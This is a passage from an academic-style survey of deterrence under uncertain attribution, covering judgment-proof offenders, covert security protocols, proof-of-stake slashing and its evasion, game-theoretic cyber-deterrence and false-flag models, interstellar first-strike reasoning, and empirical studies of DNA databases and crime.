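But people who own only y, and who face a lawsuit with probability q, will minimize

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

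where min(h, y) is whichever of h and y is smaller. They take too little care if q is less than 1 or if they own less than the harm they could do.

Suppose a $4,000 safety device would reduce the chance of a $100,000 accident by ten percentage points. It would prevent $10,000 of harm on average, so it is worth buying. But a firm that owns only $30,000 would save itself just $3,000 on average, so it would not buy the device. A firm worth $1 million would not buy it either if it expected victims to sue only three times in ten.

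The two firms behave alike but need different remedies. Courts could make the rich firm buy the device by doubling the damages it has to pay. That would not work on the poor firm, which already stands to lose everything it has. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, note that economists had used the same terms for offenders who escape and offenders who cannot pay, and propose separating the two cases.

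Lawyers call someone who cannot pay the full damages "judgment proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electricity company that might build a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage because it can lose only its own $100 million. In Becker's problem, the ceiling on the penalty matters if it is low compared with the offender's gain, but here it is low compared with the harm, so even a company that gains very little by being careless may take too few precautions.

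Shavell discussed several remedies. A government can require insurance, so that people pay for the risk through their premiums, but customers may become more careless if the insurer cannot tell how careful they are. It can also hold employers or parent companies liable, if they have more money and some control over the offender. The threat of prison may deter people with no money, though prisons are costly to society. Safety regulation avoids the problem of unpaid damages if the regulator knows what to require.

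In Shavell's model the regulator does not know how dangerous each person is, so it has to set one standard for everyone. The best single standard suits the average risk, which makes it too strict for some people and too lax for others. It is therefore often better to set a lower standard and also make people liable for harm. Those who pose the greatest risks will then do more than the standard requires. But if q or y is very low, liability adds nothing to regulation. A laboratory whose mistake could kill millions is probably close to that extreme, since it could never pay for the harm.

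Courts and regulators can also misjudge which precautions are worthwhile. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer allow for errors by both and find that the best arrangement depends partly on how competent each is.

Applying this comparison to deliberate attacks requires some caution, because Shavell assumes that everyone obeys the regulations. That is reasonable for a firm that needs a license to operate, but a safety rule is unlikely to deter a person planning mass murder. Rules made beforehand can stop such a person only if they restrict access to something the attack requires, or if someone watches closely enough to notice a violation and intervene.

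### Covert security

Cryptographers have designed systems in which cheating is possible but risky. In secure multiparty computation, several participants calculate something from their private data without showing the data to one another, for example to hold an auction without revealing the losing bids. Some protocols are safe even if participants study the messages they receive, but only if everyone follows the instructions. Others also protect against participants who break the rules in any way, but these tend to be much slower.

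Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, proposed covert security, a compromise guarantee for participants who would cheat only if they thought they could avoid getting caught. They believed that many companies and political institutions behave this way. The guarantee includes a number ε, the "deterrence factor". If a participant uses a strategy that could cheat successfully with probability p, the honest participants will catch that participant with probability at least ε × p.

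In their protocol for two participants, one of them prepares several scrambled versions of the same calculation. The other opens all but one to check them and uses the one that remains. If there are ten versions and the first participant has tampered with one, there is only a one-in-ten chance that it is the version left unopened. The protocol also splits each piece of private input into random shares, to guard against another way of cheating. With ℓ versions and m shares,

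ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1−m))

With three versions and three shares, ε is one-half, and with ten of each it is about nine-tenths. More checking requires more computation, so designers must decide how much deterrence they need.

Aumann and Lindell defined the guarantee in more than one way. In a weaker version, cheaters learn the other participants' secrets even if they get caught, which they compare to letting captured bank robbers keep the money. In the strongest version, cheaters who get caught learn nothing. The same distinction applies to attackers, who may keep or lose what they gained when they are punished.

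Asharov and Orlandi, in *Calling out Cheaters*, used the strongest version to calculate how large ε has to be. Let U_h be a participant's payoff from honesty, U_c the payoff from cheating successfully, and U_f the payoff from getting caught. Honesty is the better choice if

ε > (U_c − U_h)/(U_c − U_f)

Suppose honesty is worth 0, successful cheating is worth 10, and getting caught is worth −10. Then ε, the chance of getting caught, has to be more than one-half to deter cheating. If getting caught is worth −90, ε only has to be more than one-tenth.

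How much a cheater loses by getting caught depends on who believes the accusation. In Aumann and Lindell's system, the victim knows about the cheating but cannot prove it to anyone else, because the victim could have forged the record. A large company that cheats one customer may not care what that customer thinks of it. Asharov and Orlandi therefore designed a protocol that gives the victim a certificate of the cheating, which anyone can check and nobody can forge to frame an innocent participant.

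In Asharov and Orlandi's protocol, participants have to supply signed answers to every possible check before they know which one the other side has chosen, so the evidence already exists by the time a cheater could find out that the chosen check exposes the fraud. Requiring participants to sign all their messages would not have been enough, because a cheater who saw that the next message would expose the fraud could stop replying, which would be suspicious but would not prove anything.

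A certificate still doesn't deter someone who doesn't care about it. In *Financially Backed Covert Security*, Faust, Hazay and colleagues (2022) point out that the earlier systems work well when participants have known identities and care about their reputations. Their own system fines cheaters directly. According to slides by co-authors Kretzler and Schlosser (2022), it also lets the judge check a single step of the calculation instead of repeating all of it. *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing* (2021) shows how to calculate the deposits participants should put down before they start.

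These calculations require an estimate of what cheating is worth, which may include the secret's value to someone outside the system. In the last example, where a cheater who is caught loses 90, suppose a rival company would pay 1,000 for the secret. The threshold for ε rises to about 0.92, so a protocol that catches nine cheaters in ten no longer deters cheating.

### Deposits that a network can destroy

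Requiring a deposit is also one answer to Shavell's problem of offenders who cannot pay. In 1986 he suggested that people might have to own a minimum amount before taking part in a dangerous activity, and *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) examined the idea further. The drawback is that a minimum excludes some people who would have behaved well. For example, a chemical plant might be able to do several million dollars of damage but have an expected cost to others of only $100,000. A $2 million minimum would exclude some owners who were willing and able to pay the $100,000.

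Proof-of-stake networks require such deposits from participants. Ethereum, a large cryptocurrency network, has done so since September 2022. Computers called validators vote on which transactions to add to a shared record, the blockchain, and each validator first locks up some of the network's currency as its stake. A validator that signs two conflicting versions of the record could help someone spend the same money twice. If other validators report the two signatures, the network can destroy part or all of its stake. This is called slashing, which *STAKESURE* (2024) defines as an economic penalty for behavior that provably departs from the protocol.

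In theory, slashing solves most of the problems in Becker's model. The two signatures prove which validator broke the rules, so q is close to 1. The offender has already deposited the money for the penalty, the protocol deducts it automatically, and a waiting period is meant to stop the offender from withdrawing it first. Nobody has to find out who owns the validator. But this works because the attack consists of signing something. Bombs and pathogens don't carry their user's signature, and no government holds a deposit from everyone who might use them.

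A signature also does not show intent. Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026) note in *Too Late to Slash* that honest operators often lose stake by accident, for example by running two copies of a validator with the same key.

The penalty also cannot exceed the attackers' stake. Chung and Liu-Zhang put Ethereum's total stake at roughly $100 billion. If an attack required a third of it, the attackers would risk about $33 billion. That would deter most thieves, but perhaps not a hostile government that wanted to ruin the network, or speculators who had bet more than that on the currency falling.

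Even a large enough stake deters attackers only if the network can destroy it. Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024), in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, concluded that a network can punish attackers without also harming honest participants only if honest validators receive proof of who was responsible before the attackers can sell their stake, and then agree on a new record that includes the penalty.

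Those conditions are hard to meet if the network has to keep running while some honest validators are offline. Budish and colleagues proved that in this case no protocol can guarantee targeted punishment of attackers who control half or more of the resources. The attackers can cut themselves off, write their own version of the record as if they had heard from nobody else, and publish it later. A newcomer then sees two equally large groups with conflicting records and cannot tell which group was honest. Any rule that punished the attackers would punish the honest group if the roles were reversed.

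If there is no limit on how long messages can take to arrive, attackers who control one-third of the stake can escape punishment. They can send conflicting messages to two groups of honest validators that are temporarily unable to reach each other. By the time the groups compare records, the attackers may have sold their stake.

The results are better if honest validators stay online and messages arrive within a known time limit. Budish and colleagues designed a protocol for these conditions that guarantees targeted punishment as long as the attackers control less than two-thirds of the stake. The limit can be days or weeks, which gives people a chance to contact one another outside the network. Their analysis also supports Ethereum's practice of making validators wait a long time before withdrawing their stake.

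But a waiting period cannot protect users who have been offline for longer than it lasts. Validators who have withdrawn their deposits still have their old signing keys, and they can sell signatures on an alternative history that begins before they left. *Playing the SMR Game with Existential Honesty* (2026) describes how this could fool a returning user, who cannot tell the false record from the true one. The network cannot punish the signers because they have no deposits left to destroy.

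*Babylon* (2022) proves that no proof-of-stake protocol can guarantee punishment for such conflicts without an outside source of trust. The Babylon protocol gets that trust from a separate record secured by the computing power of Bitcoin miners. *SoK* (2026), a survey of related protocols, explains that validators can withdraw only after their request is deeply buried in that record and no proof of double-signing has appeared. Attackers would have to rewrite the outside record as well to escape punishment.

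Chung and Liu-Zhang found that attackers can avoid a penalty even while their deposits are locked. A penalty takes effect only if validators add it to the blockchain, and a large enough coalition of attackers can leave it out until they have withdrawn their stakes. Defenders of slashing have argued that such a coalition would never form, because a validator that signed conflicting blocks to see who would follow could lose its stake before anyone joined.

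Chung and Liu-Zhang constructed a way around this. Validators first register their willingness to attack in a public program on the blockchain, which does not break the rule against double-signing. If too few register by the deadline, the attack does not go ahead and nobody loses anything. If enough do, they sign the conflicting blocks and keep the penalties out of the record. Joining is worthwhile for any positive gain, however large the stake, because there is no chance that anyone will impose the penalty.

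The network could offer rewards to members who betrayed the coalition, but the coalition could require each member to post a deposit that cancels out the reward. The network could also ban registration, but validators could register anonymously.

This attack is idealized, because it needs a coalition with more voting power than creating two conflicting records would take, and the model leaves out any fall in the currency's value, which would hurt the attackers too. The attackers also cannot block punishment from outside the network's rules. Users could agree to abandon the attackers' record and continue from one in which the attackers have lost their stakes. Victims could also go to court, but then someone would have to identify the attackers.

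## Models with many suspects and uncertain identification

In Becker's model, the chance of getting caught is fixed. If several suspects could have carried out an attack, the chance varies, because how guilty one suspect looks depends partly on how often the others attack.

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models one defender who faces any number of potential attackers and cannot be certain which of them attacked. Cyberattacks motivated the model, but nothing in its mathematics is specific to computers.

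### One defender and several suspects

In the model, chance gives at most one potential attacker an opportunity to attack, which it may or may not use. The defender then receives a signal, which represents everything it knows about the incident, such as the location of the servers and the style of the malicious code. Based on the signal, the defender decides whom to retaliate against, if anyone. One possible signal is that nothing seems to have happened, in which case the defender never retaliates.

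The defender can make three kinds of error: it can perceive an attack that nobody made (a false alarm), miss a real attack (a detection failure), or notice a real attack but blame the wrong suspect (a misidentification). A single probability of getting caught, like the one in Becker's model, combines detection failure with misidentification and leaves out false alarms.

A potential attacker gains x from attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it, whether or not it is guilty. The defender loses K when attacked. If it retaliates against the guilty party, it gains y, perhaps because retaliation stops an attack in progress or discourages the next one. If it retaliates against an innocent party, it gets y − 1, which is a loss because y is less than 1. K is larger than y, so the defender would always rather avoid an attack than suffer it and retaliate.

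If the defender thinks a suspect is guilty with probability β, retaliating against that suspect is worth y − (1 − β) on average. The defender therefore retaliates if β is at least 1 − y. If y is 0.6, the threshold is 0.4.

A potential attacker must consider how much attacking would *raise* its chance of suffering retaliation. Suppose the defender would retaliate against it 70 percent of the time if it attacked and, because of false alarms, 30 percent of the time if it did not. Attacking adds only 40 percentage points to the risk, so it is worthwhile if the gain exceeds 0.4 times the harm from retaliation.

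Baliga and colleagues assume that y is never negative, so a defender that knew who was guilty would always be willing to retaliate. This assumption sets aside the problem of a defender that would rather do nothing once the harm is done.

### How one aggressive attacker makes the others bolder

Suppose there are two suspects, and the defender notices every attack and never has a false alarm, but the evidence contains no clue about which suspect was responsible. The probability that suspect 1 is guilty is then

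p₁/(p₁ + p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that each suspect attacks when it has the chance.

If both attack at 10 percent of their opportunities, each is guilty with probability 0.5, which is above the threshold of 0.4. The defender therefore retaliates against both, knowing that one is innocent. Baliga and colleagues grant that a real victim would be unlikely to retaliate against two countries for one attack. In their model, this cannot happen if y is below one-half, because two suspects cannot both be more likely than not to be guilty.

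Now suppose that suspect 2 starts attacking three times as often, at 30 percent of its opportunities. Its share of the blame rises to 0.75, and suspect 1's share falls to 0.25. The defender now retaliates only against suspect 2. Suspect 1 has not changed its behavior, but it can now attack without fear of punishment. It can raise its own rate from 10 percent to nearly 20 before its share reaches 0.4.

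The same thing happens with more suspects and better evidence. When one attacker becomes more aggressive, it looks guiltier after every alarm and the others look less guilty. The defender then retaliates against the others less often, so they attack more. This happens even if the attackers don't coordinate or benefit from one another's attacks.

This result depends on the defender considering the suspects' usual behavior when it interprets the evidence. A defender that relied on technical evidence alone would not give quiet suspects this cover, but it would punish the wrong party more often.

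Suspicion depends on *relative* attack rates. If every suspect attacks twice as often, each one's share of the blame stays the same, or rises slightly because fewer alarms are false. Suspects therefore don't make each other bolder without limit, although criminals do in some models of crime waves, where more crime overstretches the police and makes further crime safer. Baliga and colleagues proved that their model has only one equilibrium, meaning one set of strategies in which nobody would gain by changing their own.

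The model implies that a government cannot deter its rivals one at a time. If it assumes that every attack came from its most aggressive rival, all the others can attack freely. If it concentrates on two major powers and lets smaller ones grow bolder, the major powers come under less suspicion when an attack occurs. But if it becomes more willing to retaliate against every rival, all of them attack less.

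### When better evidence weakens deterrence

Baliga and colleagues found that some improvements in attribution never weaken deterrence, while others can.

| Change in the evidence | Effect on deterrence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | Helps | Each alarm is more likely to be real, so the defender is readier to act on it |
| More attacks detected, suspects as easy to tell apart as before | Helps | Real attacks make up a larger share of the alarms |
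| More attacks detected, all correctly identified | Helps | The guilty face more retaliation, and the evidence against others stays as clear |
| Some attacks too ambiguous to punish now go unnoticed | Helps | These attacks no longer blur the evidence against other suspects |
| More attacks detected, but hard to identify | Can hurt | The new alarms make older kinds of evidence less convincing |
| Stronger proof in cases that already led to retaliation | Can hurt | Cases that lack the new proof look weaker |

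A defender could benefit from detecting fewer attacks. Suppose that amateur hackers' attacks sometimes look like those of a hostile state, and that the defender never punishes the hackers on such ambiguous evidence. If the defender missed the hackers' attacks, the hackers would not become bolder, but the state's attacks would be easier to recognize and therefore to punish.

To show how better detection can hurt, Baliga and colleagues use an invented example with Iran as the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia as the suspects. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israel's attacks, and the rest look Israeli. It also misses a third of Saudi Arabia's attacks, while another third look Israeli and the last third are unmistakably Saudi. Israel attacks at 80 percent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50 percent. An attack that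 looks Israeli therefore has about a 76 percent chance of being Israeli, which is just enough for Iran to retaliate.

Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these look Saudi. At the old attack rates, an attack that looks Saudi is now Saudi only 38 percent of the time, so Iran stops retaliating for such attacks. Saudi Arabia, no longer facing retaliation for them, attacks at every opportunity. Because some of its attacks look Israeli, the probability that an Israeli-looking attack is really Israeli falls to about 62 percent, and Iran stops retaliating for those as well. Israel then also attacks at every opportunity, and Iran punishes none of the attacks, even though it detects more of them than before.

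Stronger proof can lead to more attacks even when there is only one suspect. In another invented example, an alarm goes off in three-quarters of the cases when North Korea attacks the United States and in a quarter of the cases when it does not. In equilibrium, North Korea attacks a quarter of the time. American investigators then discover that a quarter of its attacks contain a snippet of code that only North Korea uses. An alarm without the snippet is now weaker evidence of an attack than an alarm used to be, because a real attack might have contained the snippet. The United States becomes more reluctant to retaliate for such alarms, and North Korea attacks a third of the time.

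The United States still gains from retaliating more accurately. But if each attack does enough damage, the extra attacks outweigh that gain. An unblockable attack that destroys a city would probably do enough damage.

Both examples assume that attackers know how good the defender's evidence is. An improvement in that evidence that attackers don't know about can only help the defender. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, points out that attackers are also unsure whether they can stay hidden, and that this risk makes deterrence possible in cyberspace. Baliga and colleagues expect the same effects if attackers know only roughly how good the evidence is.

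### Who gets imitated

In the models so far, attackers make no effort to hide, but the victim may still be unsure which of them attacked. An attacker can also plant evidence against someone else. According to American officials, Russian military hackers did this in 2018 by using North Korean internet addresses. Such a false flag works best if the victim already suspects the party that the attacker imitates.

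Suppose a country attacks eight times a year and always leaves the same traces. An imitator that attacks twice a year and leaves identical traces carries out only a fifth of the attacks that look like that country's. If the country attacked only twice a year, the imitator would carry out half of them, and the victim would be much more likely to suspect the imitator.

Baliga and colleagues found that, other things being equal, an imitator prefers to copy attackers that are more aggressive, easier to imitate, easier to detect and easier to identify. Ease of identification matters because evidence against an easily identified attacker is usually correct, so the victim tends to believe it and looks less hard at other suspects. Better attribution of one country's attacks can therefore make that country more attractive to frame.

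The possibility of framing also helps the guilty. A country known for hacking can claim that someone else imitated it, and its reputation makes the claim plausible.

Baliga and colleagues allowed only one attacker to use false flags, to get a clear answer about which country would be imitated. If several attackers could use them, each would want to copy whichever country the others were copying, and the model would have more than one equilibrium.

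### Milder weapons and advance commitments

In the model, giving a defender another weapon to retaliate with never weakens deterrence if the new weapon is at least as destructive as the existing ones. Whatever the evidence, the defender either responds as it would have before or switches to the more damaging weapon. The model leaves out some objections to the most destructive weapons, such as the danger that threatening nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks would make nuclear threats seem normal.

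Adding a milder weapon can help or hurt the defender. Suppose using the existing weapon gives the defender a benefit of 0.6, minus 1 if it hits an innocent party, so the defender uses it when it is at least 40 percent sure who attacked. A new weapon does a fifth of the damage and gives a benefit of 0.4, minus 0.5 if it hits an innocent party. The defender will now use the milder weapon when it is between 20 and 60 percent sure, and the stronger one only above that. Attackers who leave faint evidence used to escape and now receive a light punishment, but those who leave moderately good evidence now receive a light punishment instead of a heavy one. If most attacks leave moderately good evidence, the new weapon weakens deterrence, and the defender would be better off without it.

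So far the defender has waited until after each attack to decide how to respond. It may do better to commit to a policy beforehand, for example by adopting a military doctrine and penalizing commanders who depart from it. Baliga and colleagues proved that if the defender can commit to the best possible policy, every attacker attacks no more often, and usually less. A defender deciding after an attack weighs only the benefits and risks of that one act of retaliation, but when it sets a policy in advance it can also count the attacks that the policy will discourage.

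The best policy can mean retaliating less after some kinds of evidence. In one example with a single attacker, a defender that has not committed to a policy in advance retaliates half the time, whether the evidence is clear or ambiguous, and the attacker attacks at every opportunity. If the defender does commit, it retaliates three-quarters of the time after clear evidence and never after ambiguous evidence, and the attacker attacks only when its gain is large. Because attacks are then rarer, most ambiguous alarms are false, and retaliating for them would mostly hurt an innocent party.

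The defender gains more from extra threats against rivals that are nearly undecided about attacking, and whose attacks are easy to trace, than against a rival that would attack under almost any threat. The most aggressive rival is therefore not necessarily the one to concentrate on, and the best policy does little about actors that cannot be deterred.

### Claims about strength

Attackers may not know how hard a defender can hit back. Many cyber weapons exploit software flaws that nobody else has noticed, so demonstrating one would let rivals repair the flaw. The Stimson Center (2025) advises states to improve their strategic communication and signaling, and calls cyber deterrence mainly a matter of political resolve. A government can say that it has powerful weapons without demonstrating them, but a weak government can make the same claim.

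*Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) models this problem with one attacker and one defender. The defender is either strong or weak and can claim to be either without penalty. An earlier working paper, *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (2019), gives the details and proves that the defender cannot always tell the truth in equilibrium, because if the attacker believed the defender's claims, either a strong or a weak defender would do better by lying.

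Partly truthful claims can deter some attacks. In one numerical example, a strong defender always claims to be strong, while a weak one makes the same claim about 44 percent of the time. The probability of an attack is then 0.715, compared with 0.772 in an equilibrium where the attacker ignores what the defender says.

But claims of strength deter the attacker less than admissions of weakness do. The formulas in the working paper imply that it attacks about 87 percent of the time after a claim of strength and only 41 percent after an admission of weakness. A defender that has claimed to be strong retaliates whether or not it has evidence of an attack, so the attacker gains little by holding back. A defender that has admitted weakness retaliates only if there is an alarm, and not always then. Schelling said a threat needs to come with an assurance that holding back will avoid punishment, and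 a defender that claims strength gives no such assurance.

In another example, signaling raises the probability of an attack from 0.260 to 0.729, yet the defender's average loss falls slightly, from 0.260 to 0.249, on a scale where an unanswered attack counts as a loss of 1. The defender retaliates by mistake less often, and more of the attacks come when it is strong and gains the most by hitting back. Welburn and colleagues call this "anti-deterrence".

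That result requires retaliation to make up for most of the harm. In the example, a strong defender that retaliates correctly recovers 90 percent of its losses from the attack. Retaliation might achieve this by cutting short a computer intrusion, but not when a pathogen has already spread. Welburn and colleagues also do not explain how the two sides would settle on one equilibrium when several are possible.

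Their model has no equilibrium in which attacks stop. If the attacker never attacked, every alarm would be false, so the defender would have no reason to retaliate and attacking would be safe. The argument holds only if attribution is imperfect and the defender cannot commit in advance to retaliating.

### When to assign blame

A victim may know who attacked and still say nothing. When Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building, Syria did not immediately acknowledge the attack, let alone blame Israel. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) explains such silence with a model called the blame game.

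In the blame game, the attacker is either vulnerable to blame or not. Blaming a vulnerable attacker hurts it and benefits the victim, while blaming an invulnerable one only makes the victim look weak or exposes it to further harm. A knowledgeable victim can tell which kind of attacker it faces. A victim that isn't knowledgeable has to estimate the probability v that the attacker is vulnerable, and it should assign blame if

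v > (C − n)/(g + C)

where g is its gain from blaming a vulnerable attacker, C is its cost from blaming an invulnerable one, and n is the cost of doing nothing. Suppose g is 4, C is 6 and n is 1. The victim should then assign blame if v is above one-half. If public anger at its inaction raises n to 3, the threshold falls to 0.3, so the victim should accuse someone on weaker grounds.

A knowledgeable victim always blames a vulnerable attacker. It blames an invulnerable one only if silence would harm it more than a futile accusation. By this reasoning, Syria kept quiet because it knew that it could not hurt Israel and that accusing Israel without responding would damage its own reputation.

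An invulnerable attacker always attacks. A vulnerable attacker facing a victim that would not assign blame on a guess compares its gain from attacking with the loss it would suffer if the victim were knowledgeable. If the gain is 2 and the loss is 8, it attacks if it thinks the chance of a knowledgeable victim is below one in four.

Edwards and colleagues conclude that a victim rarely benefits from improving its own attribution and can deter attacks only by reducing the attacker's gain or increasing the attacker's loss. They reach this conclusion largely because they treat vulnerability as fixed. One of their examples of an invulnerable attacker uses methods too sophisticated to trace. Better attribution could make that attacker vulnerable, and then it might be deterred. The conclusion is more convincing for attackers like Israel in the Syrian case, whose identity is known and whom the victim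 cannot punish.

In these models, improving attribution is also more beneficial when both sides do it. A country that cannot judge whether its rival is vulnerable is likely to become a victim, and may attack first because it has little to lose. A third party or an accident can also break the peace between two countries if one wrongly blames and punishes the other, which then retaliates.

A government can sometimes avoid identifying the exact culprit by holding someone else responsible. In 2008, after the militant group Islamic Jihad fired rockets from Gaza, Israel said it would hold Hamas, which governed the territory, accountable for any attack from there. According to Edwards and colleagues, Hamas usually restrained Islamic Jihad. But Baliga and colleagues are wary of a similar proposal to hold governments responsible for every cyberattack from their territory. A rocket's launch site is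 good evidence of where the attackers are, whereas hackers can route an attack through a server in almost any country.

### Suspects and punishers nobody has seen

All of these models assume that everyone knows who the players are. If the list of suspects may be incomplete, deterrence is harder in one respect. In the example with two suspects who each had a 0.5 share of the blame, if there is a 30 percent chance that the attacker was somebody the defender has never heard of, each suspect's share falls to 0.35. That is below the threshold of 0.4, so the defender retaliates against neither.

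But an attacker also has to worry about punishment by parties it does not know about. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, considers this risk for civilizations around different stars. One might want to destroy another before it became dangerous, as some American planners in the early Cold War wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a large nuclear arsenal. Korhonen argues that a rational civilization would usually hold back because it could not be sure of escaping retaliation.

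The attacker would have to find all the essential targets, hit them hard enough, and permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate. It would also have to be right that no other civilization was able and willing to strike it. Others might see the attack and conclude that they could be next. They might include colonies of the victim, or even of the attacker. If the attacker is 95 percent sure of each of the four conditions, and they are independent, the chance that at least one fails is

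1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.185

With 90 percent confidence in each, it is 0.34. Korhonen thinks a risk approaching 0.2 should make an attacker cautious if a single retaliatory probe could devastate its planet.

Without unseen third parties, the chance that something would go wrong would fall only from 0.185 to 0.143. They matter much more if the attacker knows less about them than about its victim, which seems likely. If the attacker were only 50 percent sure that no such civilization existed, the chance would rise to 0.57.

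The formula also assumes that every failure brings punishment, but survivors or witnesses would first have to work out where the attack came from and decide to respond. Retaliation could then take centuries to arrive. Even at a discount rate of 1 percent a year, a penalty 400 years away counts for only about 2 percent of its full value. Korhonen's argument therefore applies best to a civilization that cares greatly about its distant future, as one that attacks to protect its long-term survival presumably would.

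In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) asks how much unseen parties can change the case for striking first. Dam is responding to the "Dark Forest" argument, named after a novel by Liu Cixin, that a civilization should strike any other civilization as soon as it detects one. Dam examined sixteen analyses of such decisions, including the one by Baliga and colleagues, and found that ten assumed a known set of players throughout.

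In Dam's model, a civilization has located a neighbor and must choose whether to strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. The civilization wants to survive as long as possible over a fixed number of time steps, and it sticks to its choice. No attack is certain to succeed. The civilization can never be sure that it has detected everyone nearby, so a stranger might be close enough to respond in the next step. Nothing it has observed limits what strangers might do, so they might attack it, help it or strike its neighbor, whether or not they are responding to its choice.

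Suppose the neighbor is a known aggressor that will attack in every step after the first. Each attack destroys the civilization with probability 0.99. In any step, the civilization also has a 10 percent chance of being destroyed by other causes. If it strikes first, it destroys the neighbor with probability 0.9. Over three steps, counting the first, the civilization is present at the start of 2.63 steps on average if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. If no stranger intervenes, striking is better by 0.722 steps.

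Now imagine a stranger that is almost certain to destroy the aggressor before it can attack. The stranger then protects the civilization if it did nothing and destroys it if it struck. In that case doing nothing is better by almost 0.9 steps. If the civilization gives probability w to this case and 1 − w to no intervention, striking remains better as long as

(1 − w) × 0.722 ≥ w × 0.9

which means that w can be at most 0.445. Since no other stranger could do more to reverse the comparison, striking is the better choice under *every* belief that gives strangers at most a 44.5 percent chance of acting. Above that figure, at least one possible belief makes doing nothing better.

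The general theorem says that a choice which is better by m steps when no stranger acts stays better, whatever else the civilization believes, as long as the probability that a stranger acts is at most

m/(m + a(n − 1))

where a is the chance of surviving a step in which nobody attacks and n is the number of steps after the first. The theorem applies when n is at least 2 and the civilization has not observed that either choice would destroy it. Dam proved that m is always smaller than a(n − 1), so the threshold is always below one-half.

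The exact threshold depends heavily on what strangers can do. In the example with the aggressor, it falls to 0.398 with six steps after the first and to 0.039 with two hundred, because a stranger's protection becomes more valuable over time. If strangers can attack but never help, it is about 0.47 in all three cases. Distance raises the threshold, which is 0.768 with six later steps if the civilization can assume that no stranger is close enough to respond before the fifth.

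Dam's theorem is weaker than a prediction that third parties will deter attacks, because one extreme belief is enough to defeat the case for striking, and a civilization might have good reasons to reject that belief. The theorem applies equally to the case for restraint, since an unseen stranger might reward a strike or punish inaction.

Dam even gives an example in which the civilization's strike on its neighbor threatens neither of its two enemies, but draws the attention of the weak one and so protects the civilization from the strong one. The strong enemy has only one attack. Once it expects the weak enemy to attack first, it chooses a different target, because the civilization may already be gone. Over seven steps, the civilization can expect to be present at the start of 4.87 steps if it strikes its neighbor and 1.97 if it does nothing.

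## Experiments on whether being identifiable deters people

The models assume that potential attackers have some idea of their chance of being identified and respond to it. Ordinary crime statistics are a poor test of this assumption. Cities with a lot of crime tend to hire more police and install more cameras, so simply comparing cities could make it look as if cameras cause crime. Researchers therefore look for cases where the chance of identification changed for some people but not for otherwise similar people. The best cases involve thieves, people charged with assault, and volunteers playing games for money.

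### DNA databases in American states

Police who find blood or skin cells at a crime scene can compare the DNA with a database of known offenders. Being in the database makes an offender easier to identify after a crime without making the crime harder to commit, so studying these databases comes close to testing the effect of attribution by itself. Colorado began collecting DNA from some sex offenders in 1988, and by 1999 every American state had a database. Legislatures then kept adding categories of offenders, each starting on a particular date.

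Doleac (2017), in *The Effects of DNA Databases on Crime*, used records from seven states to compare men who left prison in the year before their state expanded its DNA database with men who left in the year after. Among serious violent offenders, 36 percent of the earlier group had to give a DNA sample, compared with 81 percent of the later group. The two groups were otherwise very similar. Doleac notes in an article for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, that wider changes such as greater police use of DNA evidence would have affected both groups.

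The study included about 50,000 violent offenders and 35,000 serious property offenders. Of the violent offenders released before the change, 27 percent had a new conviction within five years. Doleac estimates that having to give a DNA sample reduced this rate by 4.5 percentage points, or 17 percent. For property offenders, she estimates a 6 percent reduction, but the evidence for it was weak. When she controlled for the month of release, the estimate for property offenders fell to 3 percent and was no longer statistically significant, while the estimate for violent offenders rose to 21 percent.

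Conviction records include only the offenders who get caught, so convictions can rise even when crime falls. Suppose a group of offenders commits 100 crimes and the police solve 40. If a database reduces the number of crimes to 90 and raises the chance of solving each one to 50 percent, the police will solve 45. A fall in convictions therefore probably understates how many crimes the database deterred.

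An earlier version, Doleac (2012), reported the opposite result for individuals, with violent offenders in the database more likely to return to prison. Doleac took this as a sign that better detection outweighed deterrence. Both versions found that larger databases reduced crime overall, but the reversal is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact figure of 17 percent.

To estimate the effect on crime rates, Doleac predicted the size of each state's DNA database from the dates of the state's laws and its numbers of convictions and prisoners in 1999. She used predicted sizes because more crime produces more profiles, so directly comparing states with large and small databases would be misleading. She estimated that the growth of the average database between 2000 and 2010 reduced violent crime by between 7 and 45 percent and property crime by between 5 and 35 percent. She found no clear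 effect on burglary, perhaps because police rarely collected DNA from burglaries at the time.

A database can also reduce crime by putting repeat offenders in prison sooner, which stops them from reoffending whether or not they fear punishment. If this were the main explanation, police should have made arrests in a larger share of new crimes as the databases grew. Doleac found no such increase and concluded that deterrence was more important. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because if the offenders who were easiest to catch stopped offending first, the remaining crimes would have been harder to solve, which could have hidden an improvement in detection.

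Databases may reduce misidentification as well. Doleac quotes Peter Neufeld, a co-founder of the Innocence Project, which helps wrongly convicted people. He described prosecutors who resisted overturning a conviction even after tests showed that the crime-scene DNA was not the prisoner's. In some cases, a database match that identified the DNA's source won the prisoner's release. Schelling's point about assurance suggests that reducing misidentification should also help deterrence, but Doleac did not measure that effect.

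### Denmark's expanded register

Researchers had a better chance to separate deterrence from detection in Denmark. The country's DNA database, created in 2000, at first covered only suspects in the most serious crimes whose profiles were essential to the investigation. In May 2005, parliament extended it to anyone charged with an offense carrying a maximum sentence of at least 18 months, such as burglary or simple assault. *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders* (Anker, Doleac and Landersø, 2021) examines 66,911 charges against 38,674 men aged 18 to 30, from two years before the change to two years after it. It excludes the summer of 2005, when police departments were short of staff and had not yet stocked up on sampling kits. By October, police were adding almost 40 percent of charged men to the database, up from 4 percent.

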